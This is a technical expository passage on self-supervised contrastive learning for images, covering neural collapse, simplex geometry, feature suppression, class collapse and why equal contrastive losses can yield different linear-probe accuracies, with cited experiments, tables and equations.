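Real photographs come closer to the supervised case. Saunshi and colleagues' networks almost always matched a new view to the image it came from, so near-zero error on an instance task is achievable and neural collapse at the level of images is at least possible.

We can also keep the merging of different images but define the classes by the augmentations. In *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) put two inputs in the same equivalence class if augmentations make them interchangeable. If a shared view makes two images interchangeable, these classes are the components of the augmentation graph. Dubois and colleagues assume that every downstream task gives one label to a whole equivalence class, in which case the ideal representation is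 neural collapse over the components. Each component maps to one point, and the points form a simplex.

They prove that such a representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are equivalence classes, minus one. Suppose the four classes are cats, dogs, oranges and lemons, and the representation places them at the corners of a square in a plane. If cats and oranges sit at opposite corners, no straight line separates them from dogs and lemons. In three dimensions the four points can form a tetrahedron, so a plane can separate any group of them from the rest.

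Merging also reduces the number of labels a probe needs. With $m$ equally likely equivalence classes and $n$ labelled examples, the worst-case expected error of a probe on the ideal representation is $(1 - 1/m)^n$, the chance that none of the examples came from the test image's class. For 1,000 labelled examples, this is about 37% with 1,000 classes and almost zero with 100. But the benefit depends on the assumption about downstream tasks. In the earlier example, the fifth image joined all the images into one component, and so into one equivalence class. The assumption then held only for a task in which every image has the same label.

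### Why the images can't form a simplex

Suppose $N$ points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions form a simplex. The matrix of cosines between them has 1 on the diagonal and $-1/(N-1)$ everywhere else, and its rank is $N-1$. The rank can be at most $d$ because each point has $d$ coordinates, so a simplex needs $d \ge N-1$.

Supervised classifiers usually meet this condition: ImageNet's 1,000 classes fit into the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50. Instance classes don't, since SimCLR has only 128 output dimensions for ImageNet's 1.2 million images. For points on a sphere, the average squared cosine between different points is at least

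$$\frac{N-d}{d\,(N-1)}$$

With the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and 128 dimensions, this makes a typical cosine at least 0.088 in absolute value, whereas every cosine in a simplex would be −0.00002. A cosine of 0.088 corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees, so the images can still be well apart, but some must be closer than others.

That inequality matters for classification because in a perfect simplex a beagle would be no closer to another beagle than to a truck. If each image had its own corner of a simplex, the CDNV between two ordinary classes of $n$ images each would be $(n-1)/2$, or about 250 for the 500 training images in each class of CIFAR-100. A representation must depart from this arrangement to reflect resemblance between images.

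Several groups have worked out what replaces the simplex. *Mini-Batch Optimization of Contrastive Loss* (2023) studied the case of exactly twice as many images as dimensions and found that, among symmetric arrangements made of opposite pairs, the contrastive loss is lowest when the pairs lie along perpendicular axes. For supervised classifiers, *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) reports that collapse still occurs when the classes outnumber the dimensions by more than one, but with other geometric figures. Mini-batches also disturb the arrangement. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves, for several contrastive losses, that if training always uses the same fixed batches, the best encoder still gives partners identical representations, but the similarities between different images vary around $-1/(N-1)$ instead of all equalling it.

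Jiang and colleagues propose a general answer for low temperatures, in which each class point lies as far as possible from the region spanned by all the others. They tested it on a ResNet-18 with only ten output dimensions for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The spread within classes went to zero, and the class points approached the predicted arrangement at low temperatures. Since the points in this arrangement aren't equally spaced, training determines which class goes where. Cats usually ended up closer to dogs than to trucks, and forcing a different assignment made the models perform worse. If the same tendency holds with one class per image, similar images will become neighbours, but this is an extrapolation from labelled classes.

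### When the class is a transformation

Rotation prediction also sorts its training data into classes, but by angle of rotation, so each image appears in every class. A dog and a truck both rotated by 90 degrees belong to the same class, although no crop of the dog could be mistaken for a crop of the truck. For this task, "sharing an augmentation" means having undergone the same transformation, so two images can merge without a common view or a chain of common views connecting them.

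The output has enough dimensions for complete neural collapse, since four classes need only three. If complete collapse happened, the outputs would be four points at the corners of a tetrahedron, with every upright photograph at the same point. A probe would have to give all upright photographs the same label, so its accuracy on ten balanced classes would be 10%, the same as guessing. Training the probe on all four rotations wouldn't help, because each point would contain the ten classes in equal numbers.

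Gidaris and colleagues measured something well short of this. They trained a five-block network to predict the rotation of CIFAR-10 images, froze it, and then used labels to train a small classifier on each block's output.

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ten classes | 85.0% | 89.8% | 86.8% | 74.5% | 50.4% |

The fifth block's output contains much less information about the object than the second's, but a classifier trained on it still reaches 50% accuracy, five times chance. Gidaris and colleagues used a three-layer classifier on the full feature maps, which have 12,288 numbers per image in these later blocks. Such a classifier can use small differences that a linear probe would miss. The 50% accuracy is therefore evidence that the collapse was not complete, but it doesn't show how tightly the outputs for each angle had clustered.

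### Which classes do the features cluster by?

An image can belong to many groups, as a red bird belongs with other birds and with other red things. A network cannot collapse completely with respect to both groupings, because the red bird would then share a point with a blue bird and with a red car, making birds and cars indistinguishable. Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023) therefore studied which classes the features cluster by, and when in training this happens, in *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*.

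They worked mainly with CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 superclasses such as fish, and trained for 1,000 epochs with VICReg. This method pulls two views of an image together and, instead of negatives, uses a spreading term to keep each output dimension varied and uncorrelated with the others. To measure clustering by image, they made 100 views of each of 500 training images and computed the mean of each image's views. Nearest-centre accuracy was close to 100% when each image was its own group. It was about 41% when the groups were the 100 real classes, far above the 1% of random guessing but a long way from neural collapse.

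Clustering by image happened mostly early in training and then levelled off, while clustering by real class improved throughout. By epoch 100, the nearest-centre rule was at least 90% as accurate as a linear classifier at telling the 500 images apart. For the real classes, this ratio climbed more slowly and ended at about 75%.

Ben-Shaul and colleagues describe the image-level result as neural collapse. The evidence for this is weaker than the figure suggests, because nearest-centre accuracy can be perfect while the views of an image still differ, and distinguishing 500 images is easier than distinguishing all 50,000 in the training set.

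To test whether the network learned real classes better than arbitrary ones, they trained a separate classifier and saved its predictions at successive epochs. The untrained classifier's predictions served as arbitrary labels, and later predictions came closer to the true classes. Self-supervised training improved a linear probe's accuracy most on the least random labels and hardly at all on the most random. The CDNV of the real classes also fell relative to that of the random ones, entirely because the class means moved apart. The relative spread within classes stayed about the same. Clustering by real class in this experiment therefore came mostly from the groups separating, whereas neural collapse also shrinks each group to a point.

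VICReg's matching term improved little during training, but its spreading term kept falling, and the probe's accuracy on real classes rose as it fell. Ben-Shaul and colleagues leave open why spreading the images out sorts them by subject. Jiang and colleagues' finding about cats and dogs suggests the reason may be that room is limited and similar images can share a region more easily than dissimilar ones.

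### How close the contrastive loss is to a supervised one

Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, give a more formal account of why class structure appears without labels. They compare a variant of InfoNCE that leaves the true partner's image out of the denominator with a supervised loss that leaves out every image of the same class. The self-supervised loss pushes images of two different dogs apart and the supervised loss doesn't, but neither directly pulls them together.

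For any network and $C$ classes of equal size, they prove that

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + \log\left(1 + \frac{e^2}{C-1}\right)$$

The proof bounds the gap between the losses by counting terms in the contrastive denominator, which contains the images of the $C-1$ other classes plus at most one extra class's worth. Each term is the exponential of a cosine, so it lies between $1/e$ and $e$, and no term can be more than $e^2$ times as large as another. The gap is therefore at most 0.60 for ten classes, 0.07 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000.

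Luthra and colleagues also prove that, if the network can place each view anywhere in a space of at least $C-1$ dimensions, the supervised loss is lowest when all views of an image coincide, all images of a class coincide, and the class points form a simplex. Together, the two results imply that with 100 classes, a network that merges each class into a single point in this way has a contrastive loss within 0.07 of the lowest possible value, so the contrastive loss penalises this merging only slightly.

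The bound holds for every division of the images into 100 equal groups, including a random one, so it can't by itself explain why a network groups images of dogs together. The arrangements that minimise the supervised loss for different divisions are also incompatible. For a related reason, Luthra and colleagues conclude that contrastive training can't collapse the classes completely. After complete collapse, the representations would encode only the labels, which the loss doesn't use.

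A temperature below 1 weakens the bound further. The theorem's losses have no temperature parameter, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1. With temperature $\tau$, $e^2$ becomes $e^{2/\tau}$ in the same counting argument. At $\tau = 0.1$, where SimCLR's accuracy peaked on ImageNet, the gap for 1,000 classes could be as large as 13, about twice the loss of a network that assigns equal probability to 511 candidates.

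They used SimCLR with a double-width ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, mini-ImageNet (a small subset of ImageNet) and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits). The measured gap between the losses stayed below the bound at every epoch they checked and shrank as they added classes. They then trained linear probes with 100 labelled images per class on networks trained to minimise one loss or the other.

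| Dataset | Classes | Trained with the contrastive loss | Trained with the supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| mini-ImageNet | 100 | 72.9% | 81.3% |

Training with labels still raised accuracy by eight to twelve points. The gain was larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the theorem implies that the two losses are much closer on CIFAR-100, so a small gap in loss does not imply a small gap in accuracy. CDNV fell substantially in the supervised networks and only modestly in the contrastive ones.

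Luthra and colleagues noted that two losses with similar values need not produce similar representations. A follow-up, *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025), compared the representations directly by training a supervised and a self-supervised network from the same starting weights, with the same batches and augmentations. The representations stayed aligned, and the alignment was stronger with more classes and higher temperatures, as one would expect from the counting argument.

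Collapse by class is also incomplete in methods without contrastive losses. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, trained models on mini-ImageNet for 1,000 epochs with four methods, including MAE, which reconstructs hidden parts of an image instead of matching views. CDNV decreased only modestly and sometimes rose temporarily, but the spread along the lines between class means shrank a great deal.

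### Encoder and projector

Papyan and colleagues measured neural collapse in the features that feed directly into the classifier and its loss. The corresponding layer in a contrastive network is the projector's output. In *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning*, Weng, An and colleagues (2025) compared the projector's output with the encoder's. They trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs with a range of methods. Their measures included the silhouette coefficient, which is high when samples lie much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group, and the adjusted Rand index, which scores how well two groupings agree after correcting for chance.

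For most methods the encoder's output clustered better than the projector's on both measures, and its silhouette scores varied less from sample to sample. The exceptions were SwAV, which trains the projector's output to predict cluster assignments, and BYOL, which trains without negatives. Weng and colleagues suspect that the design of these two losses causes the projector's output to cluster.

In an experiment that followed SimCLR, VICReg and SwAV through 500 epochs on CIFAR-100, the encoder's clustering improved throughout, while the projector's got markedly worse late in training. This fits the instance-level picture, in which the loss pushes images apart at the layer where it acts, even when they show the same kind of object. However, the experiment doesn't isolate that cause, and SwAV has no negatives to push apart.

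Weng and colleagues used the finding to change the loss. Their method, ReSA, replaces InfoNCE's single right answer with a graded target computed from similarities between encoder outputs. Images that the encoder already places close together count as partly right answers for each other. Networks trained with ReSA performed better than those from earlier methods on standard benchmarks.

The table sets the three cases side by side.

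| | Supervised classification | Instance classification and contrastive matching | Rotation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a class | All training images with one label | One image, with its views as members | All images turned by one angle |
| Do human labels enter? | Yes | No | No |
| Can one input belong to two classes? | Rarely, through labelling errors | Yes, if two images share a view | Yes, if the object looks the same when turned |
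| Is a simplex possible? | Usually, since dimensions outnumber classes | No, since images far outnumber dimensions | Yes, in three dimensions |
| Is collapse complete? | Nearly, late in training and without augmentation | By image, close on a nearest-centre test; by real class, no | No, since a classifier still reaches 50% on the last block |
| At which layer? | The features that the final classifier reads | By image, expected where the loss acts; clustering by real class is usually stronger in the encoder's output | Object information is lowest in the last block |

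## When does the merging erase the features that classification needs?

A classifier that reads only the representation has to give the same answer to every input with the same representation. If training has merged the inputs into groups, the best possible classifier picks the most common class in each group. Its accuracy is

$$\text{best accuracy} = \sum_g P(g)\,\max_c P(c \mid g)$$

where $P(g)$ is the share of all inputs in group $g$, and $P(c \mid g)$ is the share of that group that belongs to class $c$.

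Suppose training merges a set of photographs into two groups. The first holds 60% of the photographs, and 90% of those show dogs and 10% show cats. The second holds the other 40%, and 55% of those show cats and 45% show dogs. The best classifier answers "dog" for the first group and "cat" for the second, and is right on 54% + 22% = 76% of the photographs, compared with 72% for calling every photograph a dog. Neither more labels nor a more powerful classifier can raise the 76%.

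Merging two groups lowers the limit on accuracy only if their most common classes differ, so the damage depends on the labels as well as the groups. If, after merging, one group contained all the outdoor photographs and another all the indoor ones, a classifier could still sort indoor from outdoor scenes perfectly.

The limit holds for exact merging, but a linear probe can also fail when the information is still there. In *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a feature suppressed if no weighted sum of the representation's numbers reproduces it exactly, and they note that the representation may still determine the feature. A poor probe result therefore doesn't by itself show that the feature is gone.

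Training can lose a class feature in three ways. The augmentations can remove it, they can make views of different classes look alike, or the network can match views by an easier feature and never learn the one that distinguishes the classes. The third way, called feature suppression, also groups together photographs that differ only in the lost feature.

### The augmentation removes the class feature

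Two bird species may have the same shape and differ only in colour. If training makes the representation fully invariant to colour, both species fall into one group, and no classifier using that representation can do better than 50% on the pair. This loss can be hard to see in the average, because if ten such pairs occur among 200 equally common species, accuracy over all species can still reach 95%.

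Networks become less sensitive to the augmentations they train on. *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised* (2022) measured the similarity between representations of original and altered ImageNet images in seven networks. The self-supervised networks were invariant to their training augmentations, including colour changes, though less so in two clustering methods. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) found that representations with less colour information gave lower accuracy on photographs of flowers and food.

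In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) directly measured the feature loss caused by rotation augmentation. They used MoCo, a contrastive method that keeps a long queue of stored negatives, to train a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with and without random rotation. They then tested how well a linear probe could identify either the angle of a rotated image or the object in an upright one.

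| Training | Angle (chance 25%) | Object |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| MoCo with rotation | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| MoCo with rotation, same angle for both views | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| Leave-one-out training with rotation | 65.2% | 80.2% |

Adding rotation lowered accuracy on the angle by almost 18 points and slightly hurt object recognition. Some information about the angle survived, since 43.3% is well above chance. Invariance explains the third row less well. When both views have the same angle, the network can match them without ignoring rotation, yet the probe still did badly. Some of the loss must have another cause, perhaps that the network saw every object equally often in all four orientations.

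The last row shows Xiao and colleagues' remedy, which gives one encoder several projectors. One projector's output has to be invariant to every augmentation, and each of the others to all but one. For the rotation-sensitive output, training pairs the original view with an extra view that has the same angle but different colours, and treats views of the same photograph at other angles as negatives. The encoder feeds all the projectors, so it has to retain the angle.

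They also trained an encoder this way with both colour and rotation. A linear probe reached 44.0% on iNaturalist, which has 1,010 species, against 36.2% for ordinary MoCo, and 39.6% on 200 bird species, against 36.7%. On the 100 ImageNet classes, where colour and orientation matter less, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 79.2%. Ordinary MoCo had no rotation in this comparison, so the gain on species doesn't isolate the value of colour information.

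### Views of different classes look alike

A random crop can also change what a picture appears to show. In *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) took four crops of one dog photograph that looked like a dog, a ship, fog and a blanket. A crop that looks like a ship may coincide with a crop of a real ship, and matching the dog photograph's crops then pulls dogs towards ships. The paper defines the labelling error as the probability that a view's apparent class differs from its source image's class.

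Their bounds on the classification loss include a separate term for how far these mislabelled views lie from the average representation of their original class. The term disappears as the labelling error goes to zero. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) likewise derives an error bound in which the augmentation matters as much as the contrastive loss. In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues construct positive pairs for which a network can align every pair perfectly and spread its representations evenly over the sphere, yet classify no better than guessing.

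The classifier usually receives whole photographs, though, and a photograph of a dog doesn't look like one of a ship. So some overlap between crops needn't erase the class features. In the earlier example of five images, one image linked the dogs to the cats, but a linear probe could still separate them.

A small model shows when the class does disappear. Each photograph has an animal, dog or cat, and a background, grass or snow, and all four combinations are equally common. Making a view turns the animal into the other kind with probability $a$, which is the labelling error, and independently turns the background into the other kind with probability $b$. For the spectral loss, a network's best choice is to use the coordinates with the largest eigenvalues, which here are

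| Coordinate | Eigenvalue | With $a$ = 0.1 and $b$ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| Background | $(1-2b)^2$ | 0.81 |
| Animal | $(1-2a)^2$ | 0.64 |
| Animal and background combined | $(1-2a)^2(1-2b)^2$ | 0.52 |

A network with two output dimensions encodes only the constant and the background. It merges dogs on grass with cats on grass, so no classifier can tell dogs from cats from its output with better than 50% accuracy. With three dimensions, the network also keeps the animal. If the two probabilities are swapped, a network with two dimensions keeps the animal and loses the background.

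In this model, whether a labelling error of 10% erases the animal feature depends on how often the augmentation changes the other features and on how many dimensions the output has. If $a$ is 0.5, as for the two bird species after complete recolouring, the view contains no information about the animal. The animal feature's eigenvalue is then 0, and extra dimensions don't help.

Chen, Chen and colleagues reduced the labelling error by simplifying the training images with singular value decomposition, which keeps only the strongest components of the data. This also weakened the links between images of the same class, which can lower accuracy. They recommend combining the decomposition with weak augmentation, extra images from a generative model, and 512 or 1,024 output dimensions. They found that weak augmentation alone still left a labelling error too large to ignore.

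### An easier feature is enough

The representation can also lose the animal when the augmentation hardly changes it, if something else identifies the photograph better. Chen, Luo and Li built three datasets to test this. One was the canvas with two digits, where enlarging one digit made the other unreadable from the representation. The number of digits alone didn't cause this, since SimCLR's representation still supported about 99% accuracy with eight digits of equal size. When the larger digit measured 60 by 60 pixels, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 raised accuracy on the small one from 24.9% to 88.5%. At 80 by 80 pixels, accuracy was only 39.9% even at the lower temperature.

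Their second dataset had a handwritten digit stamped in nine places on each ImageNet photograph. The more distinct digit images they used, the better a probe could read the digits and the worse it could recognise the photographed object. A supervised network trained on the same pictures was almost unaffected.

For the third, they gave each image extra channels encoding a random number in binary. Augmentation didn't change these channels, so both views of an image had the same number. On handwritten digits, a few bits made the probe's accuracy collapse. Other contrastive losses, larger batches and stored negatives didn't prevent this, and BYOL, which has no negatives, was also affected in a preliminary test. The random number barely affected a variational autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input.

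A few random bits are enough to matter because they help identify a view's partner. In a batch of 256 images, a two-bit number narrows the search to about 64 images, so the network must also use the picture. Ten bits give 1,024 possible numbers, and about 78% of the images have a number that no other image in the batch shares. With 20 bits nearly all do, and the network can solve the pretext task from the number alone. Each added bit doubles the batch size needed to make the picture matter again. Chen, Luo and Li concede that their datasets aren't fully realistic. Ordinary photographs have no channel of random numbers, though their colours can be a similar shortcut.

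### A lower loss with worse features

These experiments don't show whether the network trained badly or the loss itself allows suppression. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues proved that, with unlimited negatives, some networks that minimise InfoNCE suppress a given feature and others distinguish it. Their proof assumes that each feature varies uniformly over a sphere of the same dimension as the network's output. A network can then minimise the loss by outputting any one feature and ignoring the rest, because it maps both views of an image to the same point and spreads different images evenly. They also assume that no two images share a view, so suppression can occur without any augmentation overlap. The uniformity assumption is strong because it means that a single feature can fill the whole output.

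To see whether this matters in practice, they trained SimCLR encoders with different settings on two artificial datasets. They trained 33 on Trifeature, where each image has one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures, and 7 on STL-digits, where copies of a handwritten digit cover a photograph of an object. They then compared each encoder's InfoNCE loss with the errors of linear probes.

| Dataset | Lower loss went with better readout of | Lower loss went with worse readout of |
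|---|---|---|
| Trifeature, 33 encoders | colour | shape and texture |
| STL-digits, 7 encoders | the digit | the object in the photograph |

So choosing the encoder with the lowest loss could mean choosing the worst one at recognising objects. Seven encoders is a small sample for a correlation, but the larger set showed the same pattern.

Robinson and colleagues made the pretext task harder by lowering the temperature or by sampling negatives that resembled the view. Shape and texture then became easier to read from the networks' representations, and colour became harder. They proved a simple version of this trade-off, in which every network that minimises the limiting loss suppresses any feature that is the same in a view, its partner and all its negatives. Negatives that match the view's colour force the network to learn shape, but they also make colour useless for the task.

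Their proposed fix, implicit feature modification, makes matching harder without holding any feature constant. It shifts the partner's representation away from the view's and shifts the negatives' towards it, each by an amount ε. If $s^+$ is the similarity to the partner and $s_i^-$ the similarity to negative $i$, the loss becomes

$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(s_i^- + \varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

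Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one. With ε and the temperature both at 0.1, the partner's score relative to each negative falls by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. A network that has only just learned to identify partners by colour then still has a substantial loss, which it can reduce by also using shape.

On Trifeature, the change improved the readout of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains on real data were smaller. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose from 80.4% to at most 81.1%. On lung scans from a study of chronic lung disease, the share of variation in one measure of breathing capacity that a linear model explained rose from 0.566 to 0.615, while several other outcomes barely changed. The formula only requires a wider gap between partners and negatives, so the extra features the network learns are not guaranteed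 to be the ones a later task needs.

### Suppression in more recent work

*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (Tonmoy, 2026) reports suppression in a model that matches sound clips with written captions, where a clip and its caption form the positive pair. Adding a large amount of speech to the training data raised accuracy at recognising spoken keywords from 13.3% to 89.4%, but lowered accuracy at recognising the speaker's emotion from 34.8% to 21.1%.

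Further training on 7,442 clips, in which actors speak the same twelve sentences in different emotions, raised emotion accuracy to 50.8%. Training on a set four times as large, with captions that all mentioned a vocal emotion or sound, left accuracy at 21.0%. The model can match a caption such as "a man yelling, ducks nearby" to its clip by the sound of the ducks. When Tonmoy replaced these captions with 16 standard ones that differed mainly in emotion, accuracy after training on the same recordings was 31.0%, compared with 22.1% with the original captions, averaged over three runs.

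This suggests that the negative examples determine what the network learns, and that naming a feature in the data isn't enough for the network to learn it. The evidence comes from one model, and the emotion test used acted speech much like the twelve-sentence set. On a test with improvised speech, the new captions improved accuracy by only about two points.

Wu and colleagues changed the loss instead. Their Fisher contrastive learning maximises the spread between images relative to the spread between views of the same image, across all output directions at once. They tested it on points with 18 coordinates. Two coordinates traced the classes as C-shaped curves, and the other 16 were noise. The augmentation added only a little more noise, so those 16 coordinates also helped to match views. In a single reported run, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 58.0% on SimCLR's representation and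 85.3% on theirs.

On a leukaemia diagnosis task with 24 patients, their method classified 18 correctly (75.0%) and SimCLR 16 (66.7%).

### Which solution does training find?

If some networks that minimise the loss learn the class and others don't, the outcome depends on which of them training reaches. Xue and colleagues studied this in a model simple enough for proofs. Each input is a sum of three features and some noise:

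$$x = y\,\phi_1 v_1 + (y_{\text{sub}}\,\phi_2 + \mu_2)\,v_2 + \rho_k\,\phi_k v_k + \xi$$

The vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are perpendicular directions, and $y$, $y_{\text{sub}}$ and $\rho_k$ are each +1 or −1 at random. The sign $y$ gives the class, such as dog or cat, and $y_{\text{sub}}$ gives the subclass, such as fluffy or not. The sign $\rho_k$ gives a feature irrelevant to both, such as a grass or forest background, and each input has only one of the $K-2$ irrelevant features. The numbers $\phi$ are the feature strengths, $\mu_2$ is the average of the subclass feature, and $\xi$ is noise, which augmentation replaces.

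The network is linear, has $p$ outputs and is trained with the spectral loss. Many weight settings minimise that loss, and Xue and colleagues study the minimum-norm one, which has the smallest sum of squared weights. They use it to model the tendency of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, to find simple solutions.

They identify two conditions under which this solution ignores the class completely. The first is too small an output. When $\mu_2$ is 0 and $p$ is at most $K$, list the numbers

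$$1,\;\; \phi_1^2,\;\; \phi_2^2,\;\; \frac{\phi_3^2}{K-2},\;\dots,\;\frac{\phi_K^2}{K-2}$$

where the 1 stands for a constant output and the rest are the features' variances. If the class's entry isn't among the $p$ largest, the minimum-norm solution has no weight on the class feature. Take a class strength of 0.8, a subclass strength of 1, and two kinds of background with strength 1.3, each present in half the inputs. The list is 1, 0.64, 1, 0.845 and 0.845, so a network with four outputs drops the class. With five outputs there is room for everything.

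In an experiment on CIFAR-100 images with one random bit attached, increasing the output size from the smallest to the largest tested raised accuracy on the 20 superclasses from 23.5% to 57.4%. The larger outputs came from widening the whole network, so some of the gain may come from its greater capacity.

The second condition is an augmentation that alters the class features but preserves irrelevant ones. Suppose that two views of an image differ slightly in class and subclass but have exactly the same irrelevant feature, and that there are so many irrelevant features that each training image almost certainly has its own. The minimum-norm solution then ignores the class, however many outputs the network has, because the irrelevant feature already identifies every image. Handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds are a practical example, if the augmentation doesn't change the colours. In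 Xue and colleagues' experiment with 15 random bits, a larger output didn't help either.

### How labels can erase subclasses

Supervised contrastive training treats all images with the same label as partners, so it learns the class but can lose the features that distinguish subclasses. Xue and colleagues proved that every solution with the lowest loss gives all training images of a class the same representation. Some of these solutions still separate the subclasses of new images almost perfectly, because the training images don't span many directions of the input space, and the weights along those directions can take any value without changing the training loss. The minimum-norm solution doesn't separate the subclasses at all when $\mu_2$ is 0.

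Gradient descent first aligns the weights with the direction in which the class centres vary most. If the subclass feature has a large enough average, this direction includes it. Xue and colleagues proved that the subclasses then become separable early in training, but in their simulations the weights later lost the subclass feature.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with only the 20 superclass labels behaved in the same way. A linear probe's accuracy on the 100 original classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the superclasses never declined. Some of the original classes had reached about 80% accuracy before the network unlearned them.

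Adding the self-supervised loss counteracts this, because that loss pushes images of the same class apart. With a mixture of 80% supervised and 20% self-supervised loss, accuracy on the 100 classes was 41.4%, compared with 26.1% with the supervised loss alone. An equal mixture also helped against suppression, raising accuracy on handwritten digits with random bits from 61.2% to 79.4%.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) worked out how much self-supervised loss is needed to prevent class collapse. They criticise Xue and colleagues' analysis for its assumptions about the data and for using a loss that is rare in practice. Their own analysis uses the standard supervised contrastive loss and treats the representations as points that training can place anywhere on a sphere.

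Let α be the weight of the self-supervised loss, $m$ the number of classes and $n$ the number of images in each. With α at 0, the best arrangement is a simplex with one point per class, which is neural collapse. With α at 1, it is a simplex with one point per image. Lee and colleagues proved that every optimum in between belongs to a single family of arrangements that leads from one simplex to the other, and that the images of a class stay apart exactly when

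$$\alpha > \frac{mn - 1 + E}{mn - n + nE}, \qquad E = \exp\left(\frac{m}{(m-1)\,\tau}\right)$$

With ten classes and many images in each, α has to exceed 0.804 at a temperature of 0.9 and 0.549 at a temperature of 0.5. At the common temperature of 0.1, with 200 images per class, an α of about 0.005 is enough.

Features can avoid exact collapse and still come close to it. In a ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet classes at a temperature of 0.1, the spread within classes, on a scale where the total spread is at most 1, was 0.014 for α = 0 and only 0.021 for α = 0.2. It reached 0.133 at α = 0.5, where average accuracy over 11 other datasets was highest, at 69.1%, compared with 68.0% for purely supervised training and 63.1% for purely self-supervised training.

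The theory also leaves open whether the restored spread contains information about the subclass. In the optimal arrangements, all pairs of images in a class are equally far apart, so a fluffy dog is no closer to another fluffy dog than to a smooth-haired one. If real networks place similar dogs together, the cause must be something outside the theory, such as the network's tendency to map similar inputs to similar features.

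### What linear proofs can establish about deep networks

Xue and colleagues prove that a low loss doesn't determine which features a network learns, because some solutions learn the class and others with the same loss ignore it. They also show that a preference for small weights is enough to produce both feature suppression and class collapse, even when nothing is wrong with the training procedure.

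Neither result shows that a deep network ends up at the solution that ignores the class. Even for the linear model, Xue and colleagues proved only that gradient descent learns the subclasses early, and they observed the later unlearning in simulations. They conjecture that the preference for simple solutions causes the unlearning. Researchers still disagree about which kind of simplicity gradient descent prefers in such problems.

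The setting also differs greatly from ordinary image training. The proofs require the number of input dimensions to grow faster than the square of the number of training views. CIFAR images have 3,072 dimensions, while the square of the number of training images, 50,000, is 2.5 billion. In the linear model, a feature is a fixed direction in the input, and its variance determines how easy it is to learn. No fixed direction in pixel space corresponds to "dog", and in a deep network, how easy a feature is to learn also depends on the architecture. For example, Robinson and colleagues' convolutional networks always represented texture better than shape, although each feature had ten possible values.

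The evidence for deep networks therefore comes from the experiments. Subclass accuracy in the ResNet-18 rose and fell as it did in the linear model's simulation, but a match in one network and dataset doesn't establish that the cause is the same. A linear model also has no intermediate layers, so its proofs can't show whether a feature missing from a deep network's output is also missing from its earlier layers.

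## Why can two networks with the same pretext loss differ so much on classification?

When no two images share a view, each image is its own component of the augmentation graph. An expressive network can then match every pair of views by giving each image its own point. The loss depends on how these points are arranged, but not on which image gets which point. Reassigning the images can therefore change a linear probe's accuracy a great deal without changing the loss, because the accuracy depends on which images lie next to each other.

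### Four images on a square

In a small example, a network with two output dimensions receives images of two dogs and two cats, and no two images share a view. The network puts each image at a different corner of a square on the unit circle.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | dog 1 | cat 1 | dog 2 | cat 2 | 100% |
| Network B | cat 1 | dog 1 | dog 2 | cat 2 | 75% |

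A vertical line separates the dogs from the cats in network A. In network B, dog 1 and cat 1 have swapped places, so the dogs are at opposite corners. No straight line can separate the dogs from the cats there, and the best one gets three of the four images right.

The two networks have the same loss because every corner has a cosine of 0 with its two neighbours and −1 with the opposite corner, whichever images are there. With all four images in a batch and a temperature of 0.5, the partner's score is $e^2$, or 7.39, and the scores of the six negatives add up to 4.27. The InfoNCE loss is log(1 + 4.27/7.39), or about 0.46, for every view in both networks. Both networks also match every view to its correct partner.

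No images have merged in network B, so the limit on accuracy that comes from merging doesn't apply, and a classifier with a curved boundary could still sort them perfectly. Classifiers that rely on a simple arrangement, such as linear probes, do worse. This loss of accuracy also depends on having too few dimensions. With three dimensions, the four images could form a tetrahedron, and a plane could separate any two from the other two.

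### The permutation argument

Saunshi and colleagues proved a general version for $N$ images in two equal classes. They start from any network and replace the representation of each view with the average over all views of the same image. If the outputs can have any length, this never raises the loss. Image $i$ now has a single point $v_i$, and with one negative per view the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} \log\left(1 + e^{\,v_i\cdot v_j \,-\, v_i\cdot v_i}\right)$$

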